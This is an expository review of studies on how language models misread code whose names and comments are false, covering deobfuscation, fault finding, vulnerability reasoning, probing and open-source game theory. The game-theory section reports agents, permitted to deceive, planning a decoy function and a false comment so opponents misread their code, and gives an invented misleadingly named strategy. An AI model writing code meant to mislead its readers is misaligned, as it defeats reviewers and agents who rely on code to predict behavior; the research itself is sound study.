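The model's rewrites of the obfuscated code contained the wrong names in all 8 baseline runs on the physics program and all 5 on the path-finding program. In 15 of 17 runs on the physics program, the same reply also described the operation correctly, for example with the comment "Repulsion force strength" beside the name `attraction`.

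Guzmán Lorenzo counted these comments without a second rater and knew which names were wrong. The count also leaves out many runs in which wrong names persisted. A comparison of three levels of obfuscation alone produced 16 such runs. A correct comment doesn't prove that the model traced the code. Programs that lay out networks this way usually include a repulsive force, and A* is a standard textbook algorithm, so the model could have recognized the program and described what such programs do. Testing a version in which the force really does attract would help show whether the model traced the code or recognized the program.

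At the heaviest obfuscation level, `attraction` still appeared in 6 of 6 runs, but `amplification` appeared in none. That level splits strings into pieces, and Kachalov gives the default piece length as 10 characters. If the study used the default, `attraction`, which has exactly 10 letters, stayed whole, while `amplification` was split into `amplificat` and `ion`. The model seems to have repeated a wrong name when it appeared whole in the table and dropped it when it would have had to join the pieces.

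### Asking for verification and asking for a fresh start

Guzmán Lorenzo tried four prompts on the physics program, three times each. One only asked the model to deobfuscate the code. Each of the others added an instruction to verify the names, to verify that each name matched the math, or to cross-check the names because the string table might be adversarial. Both `attraction` and `amplification` appeared in the code in all 12 runs.

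Only nine of those runs included a request for verification. Nine out of nine is compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The instructions did have some effect, since replies to the verification prompts took 52.6 seconds on average, compared with 36.6 for the plain request. In CodeCrash, telling models to ignore comments was similarly ineffective when they answered directly.

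Changing the task worked much better. The table shows in how many of five runs each name appeared in the code:

| Request | `attraction` (wrong) | `repulsion` (right) | `amplification` (wrong) | `damping` (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite with correct names | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a fresh implementation, its repetition of the wrong names fell from 100% to 20% for one name and to zero for the other. On the path-finding program, repetition also fell from 100% to zero. A split of five to none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the effect is probably real for these two programs.

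The fresh versions did the same job, as far as Guzmán Lorenzo checked. All five physics programs kept the repulsion, the springs, the damping, the pull toward the center and the four original settings. The path-finding programs passed a similar check. A rewrite could still drop something these checks didn't cover, which matters to an analyst who needs to know exactly what a suspicious program does.

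The fresh-start prompt may also have steered the model toward the right vocabulary by naming the program's subject. For the second program, Guzmán Lorenzo changed the prompt to refer to path-finding instead of physics, which implies that each version mentioned the subject.

The middle row is the hardest to interpret. When asked to rewrite the code with correct names, the model used them in every run, but the wrong names also appeared in most runs. The scoring program searched the code blocks in each reply, which can contain comments. Unless it ignored comments, it would count a line such as `repulsion: 4000 // called "attraction" in the source` as keeping the wrong name, even though that line would be a good answer to the request. The same problem could explain why `damping` appeared in all five of the plainly deobfuscated programs.

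To check the scoring, a smaller Claude model judged 20 replies without seeing the program's results. It agreed with the program on 17, and in the other three it found `attraction` where the program had missed it. The true rates of repetition may therefore be slightly higher than the program measured, perhaps for the fresh versions too.

### Combustion, invoices and inductance

If the model had kept `attraction` because it sounds plausible in a physics program, an absurd name should have fared worse. Guzmán Lorenzo tested this with words of the same length:

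| Program | Planted names | Example | Runs that kept wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | All from physics | `attraction` for repulsion | 5 of 5 |
| Physics | Two unrelated words, the rest from physics | `combustion` for repulsion | 5 of 5 |
| Physics | All unrelated words | `combustion` for repulsion | 5 of 5 |
| Physics | All from engineering | `inductance` for repulsion | 0 of 5 |
| Path-finding | Plausible for the task | `penalty` for the distance estimate | 5 of 5 |
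| Path-finding | Unrelated words | `invoice` for the distance estimate | 5 of 5 |

The model kept `combustion` as readily as `attraction` but always replaced the engineering terms. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that it responds to the names as a set, replacing them when they clearly belong to another field and otherwise keeping them.

The evidence for this is mixed. Names from finance and game development also formed coherent sets, but the model kept some of them. It wrote `yield` for repulsion in 3 of 5 runs and `velocity` in 6 of 8, but never kept `acceleration` for damping in 8 runs. The sets also differ in their words and in how easily the model could recover them from the obfuscated code.

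### Faithful restoration or unused knowledge

The results allow two interpretations, and in both the model knows that the force repels. It may fail to act on that knowledge when it picks a name, or it may treat deobfuscation as restoring what the program contained, which included the word `attraction`.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar failure to use knowledge. Models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but could then fail to apply them, as GPT-4o did in some examples. Those tasks had right answers, though, and it is less clear that a deobfuscator should rename `attraction`.

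Existing tools and benchmarks give good reasons to keep the wrong name. Google's CASCADE, the system that Jiang and colleagues describe, uses the Gemini model only to find the functions that decode the string table. Ordinary software then restores the original strings, which avoids errors that a language model might introduce. Guzmán Lorenzo expects such a system to restore a planted wrong name faithfully but did not test this. The tool described in *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (2025) uses a language model to replace meaningless names, but `attraction` doesn't look meaningless. Changing a property name could also break code in another file that refers to it.

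Chen, Jin and Lin define the goal as a program that is similar enough to the original, or at least as easy to understand, which allows both readings. A program that uses `attraction` meets the first condition, and one that uses `repulsion` may meet the second better.

Restoration explains the absurd names well. A model that kept `combustion` for a repulsive force was probably copying, since the word is too implausible a description of the code to have misled it. Restoration also explains why the model used the right names when asked for new code, which has no original names to restore. It doesn't explain the engineering terms, which a model copying faithfully would have kept.

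It also fits the verification prompts poorly. A user who warns that the names may be adversarial and asks the model to check them against the algorithm has permitted it to change them. Keeping `attraction` without comment would then fail to do what the user asked, regardless of what the model understood. Keeping it with a warning would be acceptable, but the study's main score doesn't distinguish between the two.

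In a follow-up, Guzmán Lorenzo gave the deobfuscated code, with its wrong names and correct comments, to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to verify each name. Opus 4.6 flagged wrong names in 2 of 3 runs but never fully corrected the code, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same. This code no longer had a hidden string table to restore. Flagging a wrong name without rewriting the program is still part of a reviewer's job, but three runs per model can't show much.

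When the request was only to deobfuscate, restoration better explains the wrong names, and a wrong name beside a correct comment is a defensible answer. When the request asked for verification, the model seems to have had the relevant knowledge but not used it in the code.

Both might come partly from the order in which a model writes. In a line like `attraction: 4000 // Repulsion force strength`, it writes the name before it describes what the value does. The settings listed in the paper don't include any reasoning before the answer. If Opus 4.6 answered without it, a natural next test would be a run with reasoning on, where the model could work out the operation before choosing the name.

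### Scores that only count words

Searching these replies for the word `attraction` would suggest that the model had misread the force, while searching the comments for "repulsion" would suggest that it had read the force correctly. The summary scores in the Face/Off experiments are ambiguous in the same way, but the results from having models choose between two descriptions are not.

Deobfuscation benchmarks tend to treat the original names as good, even when they are wrong. Chen, Jin and Lin score results partly by their similarity to the original program, so a model that corrected `attraction` to `repulsion` would probably lose points. Running the program would not show which name is right, since it behaves the same with either.

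Exact matching can be misleading even when the original names are good. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models recover class, method and field names that an obfuscator had replaced in Java code. The best overall rate of exact recovery was 16.42%. In the paper's opening example, the Qwen model proposed `getResource` for a method originally called `getURL`, and `logger` for `log`. Both suggestions describe the code reasonably well but count as misses on exact matching, so the researchers also measured similarity in meaning.

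Asking the model about the code's behavior would avoid these problems. For the physics program, researchers could ask whether two unlinked nodes that start at rest will drift together or apart, and score the answer separately from the names in the rewritten code.

The wrong names would still deserve a separate score, because they can do harm even if the model that wrote them understood the program. A developer might sensibly strip the comments before passing the code on, to guard against false ones. That would remove the correct description but leave `attraction`, so the next model or programmer would have only the wrong name and the math.

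## Finding bugs and judging strategies in code with a changed surface

Programmers rarely need a model to predict a program's output, because they can run it. They are more likely to ask which line is wrong or whether the code is safe. Unlike in output prediction, a name can be good evidence for these questions, because it may be the only record of what the author wanted the code to do.

### Faults that models found once and then missed

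Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, gave the models that record separately. Each of their 1,307 programs (637 in Python and 670 in Java) had at least 50 lines and came with a description of what it should do. An earlier version of the study, from April 2025, had the title *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*

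The researchers planted faults that each affected a single line. A loop ran one step too many or too few, a `return` came too early, "and" became "or", or one arithmetic operator replaced another. Each model received the faulty program and its description and had to identify the faulty line. The ten models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and four open models: Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 14B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

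Haroon and colleagues discarded any fault that none of the ten models found, because they thought the program's description was probably too vague. Success rates on the remaining faults ranged from 4% to 83%, depending on the model, the language and the kind of fault. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found 45% of the off-by-one loop errors in Python, GPT-4o 33% and Llama 16%.

Each model then got a second attempt at the faults it had found, with no memory of the first. This time the programs contained behavior-preserving changes: misleading variable names, misleading comments, dead code or, in Java only, functions in a different order. The model under test wrote the new names, comments and dead code itself. The researchers also combined the changes and applied the same kind up to eight times in one program. The whole study comprises 750,013 tasks, and on the second attempt the models missed 78% of the faults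 they had found before. These are the results by kind of change:

| Change | Found again (%) | Missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 29 | 71 |
| Misleading comments | 26 | 74 |
| Dead code | 20 | 80 |
| Functions in a different order (Java) | 17 | 83 |

Haroon and colleagues do not work out what share of the 78% is due to names and comments. They attribute most of the loss to comments and dead code, but by their own figures misleading names did almost as much harm. Some of the comments may have been irrelevant rather than false, since the paper's example of a misleading comment is about summoning ancient dragons.

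One of the programs solves a chess puzzle, placing n queens on an n-by-n board so that none attacks another. The planted fault is in a loop that looks along a diagonal for other queens:

```python
# Correct
for i, j in zip(range(row, n, 1), range(col, -1, -1)):

# Faulty
for i, j in zip(range(row, n - 1, 1), range(col, -1, -1)):
```

Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the bug in an N-Queens function, a loop that stops one row early and so overlooks a queen in the bottom row. The researchers then renamed the function from `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens` and the variable `board` to `final_result`, and added a comment claiming that the function counts the queens on the board. Asked again, the model blamed a line that adds an empty list to the results. The published listing leaves out the code after that line. That code may fill the list, so it is hard to judge how wrong the answer was.

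### What a second attempt would miss anyway

Haroon and colleagues do not report retesting the models on the unchanged programs. That control is essential because they repeated only the tasks on which a model had succeeded, and some of those successes may have been lucky.

If a model has a 30% chance of finding each of 100 faults on any attempt, it finds about 30 the first time. On a second attempt it finds about 9 of those 30 and misses the other 70%, even though the code is unchanged. A model that always finds the same 30 would miss none of them. Real models are somewhere in between. In CodeCrash, three answers to the same question were all right or all wrong about 96% of the time, so random variation between runs may be small. But a model that only slightly favors one line out of 250, the average length in this study, might choose another after any edit, even an extra blank line.

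The results for repeated changes suggest that something like this happened. After one change, the models found 42.9% of the faults again in Python and 15.8% in Java. After eight, they found 29.3% and 8.6%. The first change therefore lowered the rate by 57 points in Python and 84 in Java, while each of the next seven lowered it by about 2 points and 1 point on average. The steady decline shows that the changes matter, but if their content were the main problem, the first false name or comment should not do 30 to 80 times as much damage as the next one.

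The answer format may also have hurt accuracy. Haroon and colleagues scored models on the line number they gave, and comments and dead code push the faulty line down the file, while reordering can move it anywhere. Renaming moves no lines, and it did the least harm of the four changes. Models also found mostly faults near the top, with 56% in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last. QwQ-32B predicted 99% of LiveCodeBench outputs correctly in CodeCrash but found only 4% to 19% of the planted faults on its first attempt, so the task must require more than following logic.

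The comparison between kinds of change is more reliable than the total. Dead code hurt more than comments here, whereas in CodeCrash it did about half as much damage to output prediction as comments did. This is probably because a line that never runs looks like a bug to a model searching for one. In a car simulation, for example, one model missed the incorrect calculation of the car's position and blamed a call inside the dead code.

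### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A security report must explain the flaw correctly so that someone can fix it. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that can read past the end of a piece of memory when it copies text with `strncpy`, a standard C function. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified the function as unsafe, but it blamed a different line and described the `strncpy` call as good practice. A developer who followed this advice would leave the flaw in place. Across ten models and 228 real code samples, half of them already repaired, 30.3% of the correct verdicts were based on wrong reasoning.

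To test whether models still reason correctly about code after its surface changes, the researchers chose 100 programs covering five types of flaw from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small programs with known flaws. They removed hints such as comments reading "FLAW" and function names that revealed the answer. Then they applied 26 kinds of behavior-preserving change, including new variable names and dead code, without altering the lines that cause the flaw. They compiled every altered program, and two of the researchers checked that it still behaved the same way.

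Their score, the reasoning F1, counts a flawed program as found only if the model also names the right cause, and it falls when the model raises false alarms about safe programs. GPT-5 compared each explanation with a reference. On a sample of 400 explanations, its judgments matched those of human experts about 95% of the time. In one version of the prompt the model had to look for any flaw, and in the other the prompt named the type. These are the scores before and after the changes:

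| Model | Any flaw | Type of flaw named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 → 11.9 | 67.3 → 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 51.8 → 12.0 | 68.9 → 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 → 24.1 | 51.5 → 57.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 → 72.1 | 88.7 → 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 → 57.8 | 86.7 → 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 → 22.9 | 96.0 → 80.0 |
| Grok-4 | 69.2 → 23.6 | 92.8 → 72.6 |
| Average of all ten models | 53.5 → 26.8 | 62.0 → 47.5 |

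Scores fell by an average of 26.7 points with the first prompt and 14.5 with the second, or about half and a quarter of the original scores. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, each lost about 46 points when they had to look for any flaw. But Gemini scored 80 on the same altered programs when the prompt named the type of flaw, compared with 23 when it didn't. It could evidently still explain most of the flaws once it knew what to look for, so much of its loss came from difficulty finding the flaw in the altered code.

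Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model whose score rose, and only when the type of flaw was named. Lu and colleagues found that it recognized the inserted changes, and they suspect that its training had prepared it for them. Judging from the detailed scores, it correctly explained 41 of 52 flawed programs after the changes, up from 26 of 50, but its false alarms rose from 25 to 49, meaning it called nearly every safe program unsafe.

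The changes preserve behavior, so the number of flawed programs should not have risen from 50 to 52. The two sets therefore do not match exactly, but the difference is too small to explain the average losses. A bigger uncertainty is whether the original versions in the comparison still had the revealing comments and names, which Lu and colleagues do not state directly. If those versions did, part of the drop would come from losing true information.

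The experiment can't show how much of the loss is due to names, because the researchers applied the 26 kinds of change together and report no score for renaming alone. They regard the result as a conservative estimate because the Juliet programs are much simpler than real software.

### A program named `cooperate_if_trusted`

A program can also act on someone's behalf, and other people or programs may then read it to predict what it will do. Game theorists study this in open-source games, usually based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so two selfish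 players end up with 1 point each.

In the open-source version, each player submits a program that makes the choice, and each program receives the other's source code. A player can now submit a program that cooperates only if the other program will too. Consider this invented program, which returns "C" to cooperate and "D" to defect:

```python
def cooperate_if_trusted(opponent_code):
    trust = 0
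    if "cooperate" in opponent_code:
        trust = trust + 1
    if trust > 1:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The variable `trust` starts at 0 and can rise only to 1, but the program cooperates only if `trust` is greater than 1. It therefore always defects. Now suppose that its opponent is willing to cooperate with anyone who will do the same:

| The opponent goes by | Prediction | Opponent's move | Opponent earns | Program earns |
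|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | It will cooperate with me | Cooperate | 0 | 5 |
| Logic | It always defects | Defect | 1 | 1 |

An opponent that believes the name loses 1 point, and the program's owner gains 4, so the owner has a good reason to choose a misleading name on purpose. Over ten rounds, an opponent that stops cooperating after the first defection would finish with 9 points and the program with 14, instead of 10 each.

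The opposite mistake can lose a player more points. Suppose a program named `always_defect` actually cooperates with anyone who cooperates with it. If an opponent believes the name and defects, the program will defect too, and each will get 1 point instead of 3.

Theorists have designed programs that take both ways of reading code to an extreme. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies earn 3 points each, but renaming one variable in one of them would reduce both to 1 point, even though neither program's logic would have changed. The paper also describes DupocBot, which searches for a formal proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. No valid proof exists that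 `cooperate_if_trusted` will cooperate, so DupocBot would defect and earn 1 point. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, although each one's choice seems to depend on the other's.

Proofs about ordinary programs are hard to obtain, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to approximately interpret other players' code. Such a model could make the same prediction about `cooperate_if_trusted` as either reader.

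### Language models as readers of strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested 12 models on 239 Python programs from Axelrod, a library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs average 76 lines. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and the researchers ran each program to get the right answer.

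The programs came in three versions. One was the original. The second had no comments or docstrings and had neutral class names, so that `TitForTat`, for example, would no longer give the strategy away. In the third, random strings also replaced the names of functions, variables and parameters. These are the percentages of correct predictions, with averages for the ten models that are not reasoning models:

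| Models | Original | No comments, neutral class names | Random names throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary models, direct answer | 64.7 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| Ten ordinary models, step by step | 82.5 | 82.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |

Removing the comments and class names made almost no difference on average, but random names lowered the ordinary models' scores by 5 or 6 points. The weaker models lost more. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4.1 Nano lost 13 points and the full GPT-4.1 lost 1. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that models can follow the logic of strategies without meaningful names, and the scores support this for the stronger models.

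The absolute scores are harder to interpret. The question has only two answers, and the researchers do not report how many programs always cooperate, so it isn't clear what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Mistral Small scored 40% with direct answers on the original programs, so reversing each answer would have scored 60%. The right answers also depend partly on chance, because 85 of the strategies make random choices. A strategy that defects at random in 5% of rounds would still cooperate in all ten about 60% of the time. No reader could predict those cases reliably, which may be why even the best models stay below 90%.

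Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed comments and both removed and scrambled names, but they never tested false comments or misleading names. In the version with random names, they also told the models that the names were meaningless and advised them to follow the control flow, a warning that an opponent using names to deceive would not give.

In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other over ten rounds of rewriting. Before each rewrite, an agent could read its opponent's previous program. Some agents had instructions that allowed them to mislead the opponent through the logic or presentation of their code. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, one of these agents planned a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move` and a comment claiming that the program followed a slightly improved greedy rule. A different function would make the real decision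 by simulating the opponent's next move. The submitted program had neither the decoy nor the comment, perhaps because the coding instructions forbade comments. It did keep a bland name from the plan, `score_after`, for one of the functions used in the simulation.

The agents that were allowed to deceive did not score much higher than their opponents. The programs inspected their opponents' code mostly in the first round, and the agents later adapted to how the opponent had played. A record of past moves is a good defense against misleading names, but it exists only in repeated games.

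*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used newer models, but its strategies were written in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum of money or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted nine strategies in all 81 pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 then judged the same pairings and agreed with Opus on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. The models therefore read the strategies alike, but there was no program to run as a check on whether they read them correctly.

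Glass also has a term for the problem with `cooperate_if_trusted`. It calls a strategy intensional if the strategy treats two opponents differently even though they behave identically, for example because they describe themselves differently. Being misread matters a great deal in this game because a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. But Glass did not test strategies that described themselves falsely.

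No published study seems to have given language models misleading names or false comments in an open-source game. The Axelrod programs would make this test easy. Researchers could swap the names and comments of strategies that defect with those of strategies that always cooperate, then count how many predictions change compared with neutral names. Because the question has only two answers, each false name would imply a specific wrong one, and a change to that answer would be evidence that the model had followed the name.

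## What models represent internally about variables

When a model wrongly predicts that `cooperate_if_trusted` will cooperate, its answer doesn't show whether it worked out that the program always defects and then let the name outweigh that result, or never followed the logic. In Guzmán Lorenzo's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote correct comments beside wrong names, which hints at the first explanation, but the model could also have recognized a familiar program. Some researchers have therefore looked for the correct result in the numbers that models compute internally while processing code.

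### How a probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which each layer updates. The model calculates the next token from the last token's hidden state.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. To find out whether a model distinguishes running totals from other variables, researchers could record its hidden states on thousands of programs, label each variable, and train the probe on the labeled examples. The model itself doesn't change. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

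score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h values are the hidden state, the w values are the weights and b is a constant. If the score is high enough, the probe predicts "running total".

If a probe works on new programs, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the label. That information may not be the property itself, since a probe for running totals could simply detect names like `total`. Similarly, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used a probe on the hidden state of the prompt alone to predict whether a model's code would be correct, and such a probe might partly detect how hard the task is. A flexible probe may also work out the property from simpler information, such as a list of the instructions so far. Even if the model represents the property, it may not use it.

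### Program states without execution traces

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, asked whether a model trained only on the text, inputs and outputs of programs learns what the programs do. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each program came with five pairs of starting and final grids, but the training data never showed the grids in between.

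After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new pairs of grids. As it wrote, probes predicted the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes' accuracy rose during training along with the model's ability to write correct programs.

To check that the probes were not doing the work themselves, Jin and Rinard changed the rules of the language. In one version, the instructions for turning left and right exchanged meanings. In another, every instruction got a new meaning, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward. They calculated where the robot would be under the new rules and trained new probes to predict this from the old hidden states. If those states contained only a list of instructions, the new rules should have been as easy to learn as the real ones. These are the combined accuracies for the three properties, in percent:

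| Probe | Real rules | Left and right exchanged | Every instruction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the real rules, which suggests that the model represented the robot's actual state. The advantage was smallest for the most flexible probe, which can compute more on its own. The experiment shows that a model can learn to track a program's state, but the programs had no variables, loops or conditions, so it didn't test what happens when a name contradicts that state.

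Later work examined how such tracking develops. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained models to follow objects through a series of rearrangements and found that they consistently learned one of two methods. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), a model first learned shortcuts tied to particular lines of a program. It then learned a general way to trace a variable's value, which built on the shortcuts instead of replacing them. A model that can trace code may therefore still contain shortcuts that cause errors.

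### Counters, totals and flags

A variable's role is the way its value changes while a program runs. Jorma Sajaniemi, who studied how people learn programming, defined eleven roles in the early 2000s. A stepper, such as a loop counter, goes through a predictable series of values. A gatherer accumulates values, a most-wanted holder keeps the best value so far, and a one-way flag changes at most once, for example from false to true. In the summing function misnamed `find_max`, the variable `largest` is a gatherer, but its name suggests a most-wanted holder.

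In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that detect all eleven roles automatically and applied them to 126,926 files of real code in five programming languages. They trained linear probes on four layers each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The test paired variables that have a role with similar variables that don't. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a variable with the role above one without it, so guessing gives 50%. Averaged over roles and layers, the probes scored between 90.6% and 91.3% across the five models.

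The researchers also trained classifiers that saw only the variable's name or only the text of the code up to that point. On 100 pairs per role, they then gave the variables neutral names:

| What the classifier sees | Score with neutral names (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 87.8–88.7 | 0.6–1.7 |
| Text of the code | 72.3 | 1.7 |
| Name only | 49.2 | 11.0 |

Replacing a variable's own name with a neutral one barely affected the probes' accuracy, but the other names and the comments were unchanged and could still reveal its role. Because the replacement names were neutral, this test also can't show whether a probe would still recognize a gatherer misleadingly named `largest`.

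Another test changed what the variables do. For example, replacing `total = total + number` with `total = number` turns a gatherer into a variable that holds only the latest value. In 81–88% of 1,698 such pairs, the probes scored the old role higher for the original variable than for the edited one, compared with 75% for the classifier that saw the code's text. But the scores usually didn't fall enough to change the yes-or-no classification, and the probes still assigned the old role to 68–71% of the edited variables. The hidden states evidently reflect the variable's behavior, but also much that stays the same when the behavior changes.

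The information also appears only after the model has processed the operation. In one of the layers tested, probes ranked the original above the edited version only 50–59% of the time at the variable's own position, but 79–92% of the time at the end of the statement. This is expected because the model reads the first `largest` in `largest = largest + number` before the plus sign.

To test whether models use this information, Vasson and colleagues changed the hidden states of Gemma models as they wrote short programs. They looked for internal features that were active when a variable had a certain role, then removed or strengthened them. Removal made the role disappear in 244 of 387 cases, but only 21 of the resulting programs passed their tests. Strengthening a feature rarely produced the missing role. Neither method was clearly better than changing random features at altering a role while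 keeping the program correct. The probes show that information about roles is present, but there is little evidence that these features control what the models write.

### A false word inside the model

Replacing part of a model's internal activity can also show where a false name takes effect. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In one version the names and comments fit the code. In another, a small change to a name or comment makes it false. In the third, the words stay the same but a small change to the code makes them false. This is a simplified illustration of a false name:

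```python
def is_odd(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

For 4 the function returns True, because the remainder after division by 2 is 0, but the name suggests False. These are the percentages of correct output predictions:

| Model | Words fit the code | False words | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
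| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

The average loss was 39.7 points, and many of the wrong answers were the ones the words suggested, so the models pass a directional test. The size of the loss is partly due to how the pairs were selected. A pair of versions was kept only if at least one of the four models answered correctly when the words fit and followed the false words when they didn't, which guarantees a failure in at least a quarter of all combinations of model and pair.

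The models made the same mistake when they wrote unit tests, which compare a function's output with expected results. Between 18% and 42% of the expected results followed the misleading words. Up to 15% of the checks used inputs for which the words and the code imply the same result, so those checks would pass without revealing the conflict.

Abdelsalam and colleagues used activation patching to find where the false word has its effect. They ran a model on two versions of a function and saved the hidden states. Then they reran one version, replaced one token's hidden state with the saved one from the other version, and measured how far the model's preference moved toward the other version's answer. A score of 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete switch.

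Replacing the model's internal state at the changed word had a median score of 1.01, with the strongest effect around layer 2. Replacing the state at the last token before the answer scored 1.00, usually around layers 23 to 26 of 28 or 32. Both results are expected because replacing the changed word's state in the earliest layers is almost the same as editing the prompt, and the last token's state in the late layers nearly determines the answer.

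In the middle layers, around 10 and 11, a few other tokens had a median patching score of 0.52. In a Qwen2.5 example about even and odd numbers, one of these tokens was the `0` in the code's test. The false word had thus affected how the model represented the code itself well before the model settled on an answer. This fits the idea that a name changes how a model interprets the instructions better than the idea that it overrides a finished result at the last moment. But patching only measures which of two answers a model prefers, not whether the model had also worked out the correct one.

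### Correct answers that get lost

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for the correct answer directly in the model's hidden states. They wrote 24,300 short Python programs with random identifiers, each program producing a single digit. At every layer, they used a probe to predict the digit from the hidden state. They also moved that hidden state into a prompt without the code and ran the model's remaining layers to finish the calculation. If these layers produced the right digit, the answer was in a form the model could use.

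In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which has 28 layers, the probe decoded the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it. With only ten possible digits, a probe can be right by chance at one layer, but the main findings held when the researchers required it to be right at two or three layers in a row.

The model sometimes reached a usable correct answer in an earlier layer but still gave a wrong one. The share of such cases rose from 25.4% to 47.5% when a calculation grew from two steps to four. Putting the earlier hidden state back into a later layer restored the correct answer in 47.8% of these cases, averaged over six types of program. In other cases, the probe could read the correct answer from a hidden state, but the model never made it usable. Inserting that hidden state into the last few layers corrected 22–38% of these cases, depending on the type of program.

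These rates probably overstate what a practical fix could achieve, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose which hidden state to put back. Still, they show that a model may have computed the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. The random names carried no meaning, so something other than a misleading name caused these losses.

### Restoring types after renaming

Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, tried to reverse the damage from renaming. Their models had to fill in a missing type, such as `str` for text, in a Python or TypeScript program. They started with types that a model predicted correctly, then renamed variables or types and deleted other type labels, one edit at a time, until the model got the answer wrong. In one program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made the model predict the type `Repository`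 instead of `dict`.

For hundreds of such programs, they recorded the hidden state just before the answer in the original and edited versions. The average difference between the two is called a steering vector:

steering vector = average of (state for original program − state for edited program)

They then added this vector to the hidden states for new edited programs, usually in five neighboring layers. All the models had failed on these programs, so accuracy without steering was zero. In TypeScript, steering in the middle layers corrected 50–60% of the answers, depending on the model, when the programs contained any mix of edits, and up to 80% when the only edits were renamed types.

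Renamed variables were much harder to repair. An earlier version of the study, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), gives exact figures for two StarCoderBase models, with random vectors as a control. These are the percentages of wrong answers corrected:

| Model and edit | Python, steering | Python, random | TypeScript, steering | TypeScript, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, variables renamed | 24 | 17 | 29 | 26 |
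| 1B, types renamed | 90 | 10 | 75 | 11 |
| 7B, variables renamed | 20 | 11 | 26 | 9 |
| 7B, types renamed | 84 | 7 | 69 | 7 |

In the smaller model, steering corrected only slightly more of the TypeScript errors caused by renamed variables than a random perturbation did. In many of those errors, the model must have scored the right and wrong answers almost equally, so any disturbance could change its answer.

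Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a reliable way to predict types that unusual names fail to activate. Steering vectors from one language also worked in the other, so they don't just capture the habits of a single language. Steering almost always did better than prompts with two worked examples. Their conclusion is well supported for renamed types but much less so for renamed variables. Steering worked worst when the model's wrong type was still valid but too general, such as `dict` instead of a custom type called `Config`. In some of these programs, the variable's original name may have been the best clue to the exact type.

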